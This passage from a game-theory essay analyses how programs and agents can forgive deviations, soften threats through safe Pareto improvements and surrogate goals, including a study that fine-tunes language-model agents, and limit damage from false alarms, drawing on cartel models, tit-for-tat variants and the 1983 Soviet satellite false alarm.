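The proof also assumes that the players choose their programs independently, so player 2's decision to forgive cannot affect whether player 1 submits a program that deviates. Player 1 may still have guessed that player 2 would forgive, and chosen his default accordingly. His program looks the same whether he wrote it out of stubbornness or because he expected forgiveness, so player 2 cannot make his forgiveness depend on player 1's reason.

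In the territorial dispute, when failure to agree meant war, demanding everything was better than giving in only if the other country would yield with a probability above 1/3. With a floor of 0, a country that demands everything can do no worse than one that gives in, however unlikely the other is to yield. Because both countries know that there will be no war, both have reason to make demands that would have been reckless when war was possible.

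DiGiovanni recognizes this as a form of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He expects players to renegotiate only with opponents whose demands have not risen as a result, and he distinguishes two standards for this. Under participation independence, a player demands what he would have demanded if his opponent had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, a player demands what he would have demanded if he had known beforehand that his opponent would refuse. A player who asks everyone for 60 percent, but would have asked for only 50 percent without the prospect of a safety net, meets the first standard but not the second.

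Deterrence seems to need the stricter standard, foreknowledge independence, because a potential deviator has to choose as though the punishment would be carried out. This standard is also harder to verify. Player 2 can read what player 1's program does with opponents who refuse to renegotiate, but not what player 1 would have written had he expected to meet one. DiGiovanni leaves open whether players need foreknowledge independence, but it is difficult to see how they could keep forgiveness from encouraging deviation without it.

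### Carrying out the threat in a less harmful form

Renegotiation programs are one example of a safe Pareto improvement. Such an improvement changes how the players settle a conflict and leaves none of them worse off, however they would have played without the change. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea for players who act through representatives and cannot predict what the representatives will do.

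In the main example, two countries want the same desert. Each can send its army to claim the desert or use it only to defend its existing territory. If both send their armies, they fight a devastating war. Each could also send only its leaders to make the claim, with no army ready, but this would leave it open to invasion, so neither would choose it alone.

Oesterheld and Conitzer have each country instruct its representative to use leaders instead of armies, and to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The representatives then face the same choice as before under different labels. If they would have demanded the desert with armies, they should now demand it with leaders, and if both demand it, the leaders clash and nobody dies.

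The result assumes that the representatives ignore any option that is always worse for them than another, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption matters more, since it allows the countries to remove the harm of conflict without making their representatives any bolder, because the representatives still evaluate the clash as a war.

One player can do something similar alone by giving his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what he cares about. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob instructs his agent to mind Alice burning $100 as much as it minds the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead,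 at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success. If Bob's agent refuses and she carries out that threat, she loses $100 and Bob loses nothing.

Alice will accept the substitute only if she believes that Bob's agent treats the two threats alike. Oesterheld and colleagues tested how well they could make language models do so, using 101 scenarios in which a model could either give in or refuse. Fine-tuning and a three-step method both worked much better than prompting a model to adopt the goal. The three-step method detects a substitute threat, translates it into the ordinary threat it replaces, and has the model respond to the translation in a fresh context. This method also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behavior. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so the size of the differences may not carry over to current models.

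They use a fresh context because a model may be less inclined to give in if its context shows that the threat is a substitute that would do its user no real harm. Under the three-step method, this information is never in the model's context when it decides. Bob, however, does know that Alice can only burn her own money, and if he takes more risks as a result, he weakens her threat in another way. DiGiovanni therefore stresses that the order matters. If the owner adopts the surrogate goal before deciding what to demand, the agent that makes the decision still has something to lose.

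### Reducing the gain along with the loss

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes another way to soften a punishment, one that doesn't rely on an agent to value a harmless event as if it were harmful. The players first commit to a real outcome for each combination of tokens, such as words on slips of paper, and then choose their tokens. The paper's example is based on the game of Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and both suffer badly if both dare. Player 2 can also concede, which he would never choose on his own but which gives the two players a total payoff of 8.

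| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if player 1's token is "dare" and player 2's is "swerve", player 2 actually concedes, which gives payoffs of 8 and 0, and player 1 pays him 3. Every payoff v in the original game becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so neither player is worse off in any row.

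The transformation also leaves the incentives unchanged. In the original game, a player who dares instead of swerving gains 2 if the other swerves and loses 10 if the other dares, so daring is worthwhile only if the other dares with a probability below 1/6. In the token game the gain is 1 and the loss is 5, so the threshold is still 1/6. A milder punishment deters as well as a harsh one if the reward for risking it shrinks in the same proportion. Ordinary threats fail when forgiveness removes the loss L but leaves the gain g unchanged.

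Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend the method to players who can destroy some of their own payoff or sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the tokens. With outsiders involved, a safe improvement exists in almost any game in which one player's gain is not always the other's loss. In their tests on randomly generated games, improvements were substantially more frequent and larger with payments between the players than with earlier methods.

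All of this depends on binding commitments. To give each player −2 when both tokens are "dare", the players draw lots between a real crash, worth −9 to each, and a safe outcome, worth 3 to each, with a 5/12 chance of the crash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify afterwards, which would expose a player who broke his word alone. But if the draw selects the crash, both players would rather break their word together and take 3 instead of −9. If they expect to do that, two "dare" tokens are worth 3 to each player, the same as a player gets by swerving when the other dares. Daring then pays the same as swerving against an opponent who dares and 1 more against an opponent who swerves, so both will dare.

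## Accidental punishment and the cost of being unable to forgive

Code that nobody can override will carry out a punishment even after a false alarm. If a threat deters everyone, punishment happens only after false alarms. Green and Porter (1984) showed this in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* for a cartel whose members cannot see how much the others produce.

The firms see only the market price, which depends on their total output and on chance changes in demand. They agree on a trigger price and restrict output as long as the market price stays above it. If the price falls below it, they start a price war, producing the larger Cournot quantities for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that overproduces earns more at once but makes a price war more likely, and in equilibrium the added risk cancels the gain. As a result, "no firm ever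 defects from the cartel," but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. In one numerical example, a war starts about once a year and lasts ten weeks, which is close to Porter's estimates for American rail freight in the 1880s.

Every firm can work out that the others have kept to the agreement, so it can infer that a low price reflects only weak demand. Green and Porter explain that if the firms ignored low prices, restricting output would not be profitable the rest of the time. The firms therefore want the threat to exist before the price falls. Once it has fallen, they would all be better off skipping the price war, so the equilibrium fails the weak test for renegotiation-proofness. When a threat deters more reliably, the punisher can be more confident that the accused is innocent and has a stronger reason to forgive.

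### What false alarms cost

The calculations below use only the definitions of g, L and K and do not come from the literature. Let q be the probability that a deviation sets off an alarm, and ε the probability of an alarm in a period when nobody has deviated. After an alarm, the players carry out a punishment with probability p and then resume cooperation. Deviating raises a player's risk of punishment from pε to pq, so the threat deters if

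p(q − ε)L ≥ g.

The lowest sufficient p is g/[(q − ε)L]. At that probability, a player who never deviates expects to lose pεL in each period, which equals

εg/(q − ε).

L has dropped out. A punishment that is a hundred times worse needs only a hundredth of the probability, so the expected accidental loss is the same. The next table compares two punishments for ε = 0.01, q = 0.9 and g = 1, without discounting:

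| | L = 10 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest sufficient p | 0.112 | 0.00112 |
| Chance of at least one accidental punishment in 1,000 periods | 67.5% | 1.1% |
| Expected accidental loss over 1,000 periods | 11.2 | 11.2 |

Since cooperation earns each player 2,000 over the same time, a loss of 11.2 is a small price for deterrence.

This loss is proportional to g, so the players can reduce it by making deviation less tempting. Green and Porter mention that a cartel does best to give up some profit in normal times so that it needs fewer or shorter price wars.

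Better evidence also reduces the expected loss. Dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by ε gives g/(q/ε − 1), so the loss depends on how much more often alarms follow deviations than honest play. Suppose the players respond only to a stricter alarm, which catches only half of all deviations but gives a false alarm just once in 1,000 periods. The ratio q/ε rises from 90 to 500, and the expected loss falls from 0.011 to 0.002 a period. But L must now be at least 2, compared with 1.12 before, because more deviations go undetected. Harsher punishments therefore have one advantage, which is that they let the players require stronger evidence.

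### When the expected loss misleads

With L = 10, there is a 99 percent chance that a player will lose no more than 40 in total to accidents over 1,000 periods. With L = 1,000, the player will almost always lose nothing, but any loss will be at least 1,000. If a loss of that size represents the destruction of a company or a city, later periods cannot make up for it. A player could reasonably prefer the smaller punishment even though the expected loss is the same.

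The players may also have the wrong value for ε. If false alarms occur in 1 percent of periods, they will see about ten in 1,000 periods and can check their estimate. But if they reserve a severe punishment for an alarm that they believe goes off falsely once in 100,000 periods, they would learn little from 1,000 periods without a false alarm. Even if the true rate were 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times higher, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time.

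Correlated faults are a further problem. At L = 1,000, the lottery has to result in no punishment after about 999 of every 1,000 false alarms. If the fault behind one false alarm in 100 also makes the lottery trigger punishment, accidental punishments become more than ten times as frequent. At L = 10, the same fault would make them only 8 percent more frequent, because the lottery already triggers punishment after one alarm in nine. If many pairs of players use the same faulty program, they may all suffer the accident at once.

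### Forgiving accidents but not deviations

If the players forgive accidents and deviations equally often, they have to raise p to keep the threat strong enough, so the accused is punished exactly as often as before. Once p reaches 1, any more forgiveness makes the threat too weak to deter deviations.

The result is different if the players can tell accidents from deviations. If they forgive nine accidents in ten and no deviations, the expected accidental loss becomes

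0.1εg/(q − 0.1ε),

or about 0.0011 a period, a tenth of what it was. At L = 10, the chance of at least one accidental punishment in 1,000 periods falls from 67.5 to 10.5 percent.

They don't need to judge perfectly. If they also forgive half of all deviations by mistake, they have to double p, but the loss from accidents is still only a fifth of the original. Forgiveness helps as long as they are more likely to forgive an accident than a deviation. But a deviator who knows this will try to make his deviation look like an accident.

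*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) opens with a British officer's story from the First World War trenches. During an informal truce, a salvo landed near his men, and a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologize, blaming "that damned Prussian artillery." Anyone planning another attack could have made the same apology, but Au and Nau think the British believed it because the German infantry had been keeping the peace.

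Au and Nau's program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma also relies on the other player's record. It looks for patterns in his play, for instance that he always cooperates after both players have cooperated. If he breaks a pattern, the program continues for a few periods as though nothing had changed. It treats the break as a change of strategy, and responds, only if the new behavior persists. Au and Nau entered nine versions in a 2005 tournament in which random errors reversed 10 percent of all moves. Seven finished in the top ten of 165 entries. The best came third, behind two programs that each gained points from a group of accomplices.

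Au and Nau acknowledge that the program is slow to retaliate against a real change, but they consider this a minor drawback because cooperation is hard to restore once it has collapsed. The tournament results support this view, but the other entrants had not designed their programs to exploit this one. Because a single deliberate defection looks exactly like an accident, an opponent who knew the method could defect once, cooperate until his record looked good again, and then defect again. The program is therefore good at telling accidents from lasting changes of strategy, but poor at telling them from occasional cheating.

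### How one accident leads to others

So far, each false alarm has led to at most one punishment. The damage can be much greater if each player's program treats the other's punishment as a new deviation. The table shows the moves of two programs, program 1's first, with C for cooperation and D for defection. In the first two columns, an accident in period 2 turns program 1's cooperation into a defection. In the last column, both programs cooperate in period 2, but program 2 wrongly registers a defection.

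| Period | Tit-for-tat, accidental move | Contrite tit-for-tat, accidental move | Contrite tit-for-tat, false reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| 2 | D, C | D, C | C, C |
| 3 | C, D | C, D | C, D |
| 4 | D, C | C, C | D, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C | C, D |

After an accidental defection, two tit-for-tat programs take turns defecting until another accident occurs. At δ = 0.9, the players' combined payoff is about 20 instead of 40. The players would gladly stop, but they cannot if nobody can change the code.

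The next accident may restore cooperation, but it is just as likely to lead to mutual defection. Timmermans (2021) calculates in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* that even very rare errors reduce cooperation between two tit-for-tat players from 100 to 50 percent in the long run. In Farrell and Maskin's version of the game, each player would then average a payoff of 1 per period instead of 2. Geritz (2011) notes in *Evolution and the Theory of Games* that tit-for-tat can also go wrong without an actual defection, if one player misreads the other's move.

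Contrite tit-for-tat avoids the spiral by tracking each player's standing. A player loses good standing by defecting when he should have cooperated, and regains it by cooperating once. Each player defects only when his own standing is good and the other's is bad. After the accident in period 2, program 1 is in bad standing. It therefore cooperates in period 3 while program 2 defects, and it does not retaliate, because program 2 was entitled to defect.

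This is the same as one period of penance. The accident costs the two players a combined 3.8, compared with 20 under tit-for-tat.

In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) used tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis to compare contrition with generosity, which leaves some defections unpunished. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players who had not adapted to errors. Contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players who had adapted, because it restored cooperation quickly without exposing a player to exploitation.

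Generosity can stop a spiral of retaliation even if it does not distinguish accidents from deviations. Suppose each program answers a defection with probability s. One accident then leads on average to s/(1 − s) further defections. At s = 1 they never end, while at s = 0.5 the average is one. In Farrell and Maskin's game at δ = 0.9, s must be at least 0.37 to deter a defection, the same as for a penance decided by lottery. At that level, an accident causes only about 0.6 further defections, but the threat only just deters defection, so an opponent with slightly more to gain will defect. In a comparison Timmermans wrote for a bachelor's seminar, no opponent could exploit contrite tit-for-tat, and it did about as well as a generous version that answered 80 percent of defections.

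Contrition is vulnerable to errors of perception, as the last column of the table shows. Program 2 has registered a defection and punishes it in period 3. Program 1 has no record of having defected, so it registers the punishment as an offence and punishes program 2 in period 4. Each program then treats its own defections as justified and the other's as new offences, and the two alternate just as tit-for-tat programs do. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) confirms this weakness in contrite tit-for-tat, although the strategy handles errors of implementation well. The paper also describes Prudent Pavlov, a strategy based on simpler conventions about standing that is immune to both kinds of error.

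The spiral would also stop if both programs relied on one shared record, even when the record was wrong. Player 1 might know he was innocent, but he would still accept the penance, because refusing would restart the spiral. A false alarm would then lead to one period of penance instead of a feud.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, concluded that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that a real attack would have involved a barrage. He also distrusted the satellites, and ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual.

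The likely cause was reflected sunlight. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* explains that the designers had chosen the satellite's viewing angle to keep out the sun's background signal, but on this occasion the angle greatly increased it. If so, the reports of four more missiles did not confirm the first, because all five probably came from the same fault.

Accounts differ on what Petrov did next. In one account in the National Security Archive, he decided not to notify his superiors. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), he reported the alarm to a higher command center as false. Either way, the popular belief that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is probably wrong. According to Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), the computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and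 at least three further levels would have assessed this one. Even if all of them had believed it, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which makes it possible to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything.

The Soviet command would have waited for confirmation of an attack before launching, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, it did not have to respond. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single explosion, presumably because they would have assumed it was an accident.

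They could wait because they expected enough weapons to survive an attack. One Soviet document estimated that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Waiting would have weakened deterrence much more if an attack could have destroyed the whole arsenal.

The Soviet leadership also considered a system close to fixed code, which became known as the Dead Hand. A reserve command post would issue the launch order automatically once it had detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. One proposal was to activate the system during a crisis and tell the adversary, which would presumably have discouraged an attempt to destroy the leadership first. According to Podvig, the idea did not win enough support, and the system never operated in this way.

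The Soviet Union never explained its procedures to the United States, so any restraint they allowed can hardly have encouraged an American attack. A program that deters by showing its code lacks this advantage, because a potential deviator can read the conditions under which the program will forgive.

### Between full forgiveness and none

A penance does less damage than mutual defection when an alarm is false, because part of what the accused loses goes to the other player. At the lowest sufficient p, the accused expects to lose εg/(q − ε) a period under any punishment, and the punisher K/L times as much. The table shows their combined loss over 1,000 periods for alarms that accuse one of the players, with δ = 0.9 and the same ε, q and g as before:

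| Punishment | L | K | Lowest sufficient p | Combined accidental loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period of mutual defection | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.62 | 22.5 |
| One period of penance | 2.7 | −0.9 | 0.42 | 7.5 |
| Fine of 2 to a third party | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 11.2 |
| Fine of 2 to the injured party | 2 | −2 | 0.56 | 0 |

If false alarms are equally common for both players, the fines they pay each other even out over time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players give up no deterrence by using penance. But the alarm has to identify the deviator, and in Green and Porter's model a low price does not reveal which firm deviated. The punisher also gains from every false alarm, so he should not control the detector.

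Capping the severity of punishment limits the worst accident without reducing the expected loss, but it leaves large temptations undeterred. If L cannot exceed 10, even certain punishment deters only gains of up to 8.9. A smaller punishment must also be more likely to be carried out to deter the same gain. A punishment of 1,000 deters a gain of 1 even if there is a 99.8 percent chance that someone will call it off, while a punishment of 10 fails to deter that gain once the chance exceeds about 89 percent. Capping a program's consecutive retaliations ends a spiral, but an opponent who knows the limit can keep defecting until the program stops retaliating.

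Delaying punishment gives the players time to check an alarm. Suppose they punish only if a second detector confirms the alarm. This detector confirms 90 percent of real deviations and 1 percent of false alarms. If the two detectors fail independently, the expected accidental loss falls from 0.011 to 0.00012 a period. If half of all false alarms come from a fault that affects both detectors, the loss falls only to 0.0063. Independence between the detectors therefore matters more than the number of warnings. The Soviet Union apparently recognized this after 1983. Peace Magazine reports that in 1984 the Soviets began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that they could always watch the American missile fields from two very different angles.

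The deviator can go on deviating while the players investigate. They can take a long time to investigate if the punishment is permanent defection and nobody can cancel it. At δ = 0.9, this threat still deters a player who can defect for ten periods before the punishment begins, but not one who can defect for eleven. A single period of penance fails to deter him if he can defect for more than two. The players could lengthen the penance for each additional defection, up to the ten periods that a deviator will accept.

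Who reviews the evidence also matters. A punisher who would lose by punishing has a reason to find that the deviation was an accident, which makes the review a way to renegotiate, while one who would gain has a reason to find the accused guilty. A reviewer with no stake in the outcome avoids both problems. So does a rule that the players fix in advance, though a deviator can study it.

If the punishment is a fine, the players can collect it at once and refund it if they later discover a mistake. This avoids the harm caused by delay, and if nine in ten mistakes are discovered, refunds reduce the loss from accidental punishment to about a tenth. But the accused must have enough money to pay the fine, and the injured party must be willing to give it back.

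Players can also agree on a less harmful substitute for the punishment, such as the clash between leaders that replaces a war in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* mentions another, a lottery for a disputed territory in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war. After an accident, one side would then lose territory, but nobody would die.

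However, the lottery encourages excessive demands, as does the floor that renegotiation programs put under both payoffs. If two evenly matched sides both demand a territory worth 100, each gets 50 on average, so neither has any reason to give in. They could use the lottery only when it was unclear whether an attack had occurred, and keep the threat of war for clear cases. An attacker would then try to make his attack look like an accident, so this rule would deter only attacks that are hard to disguise.
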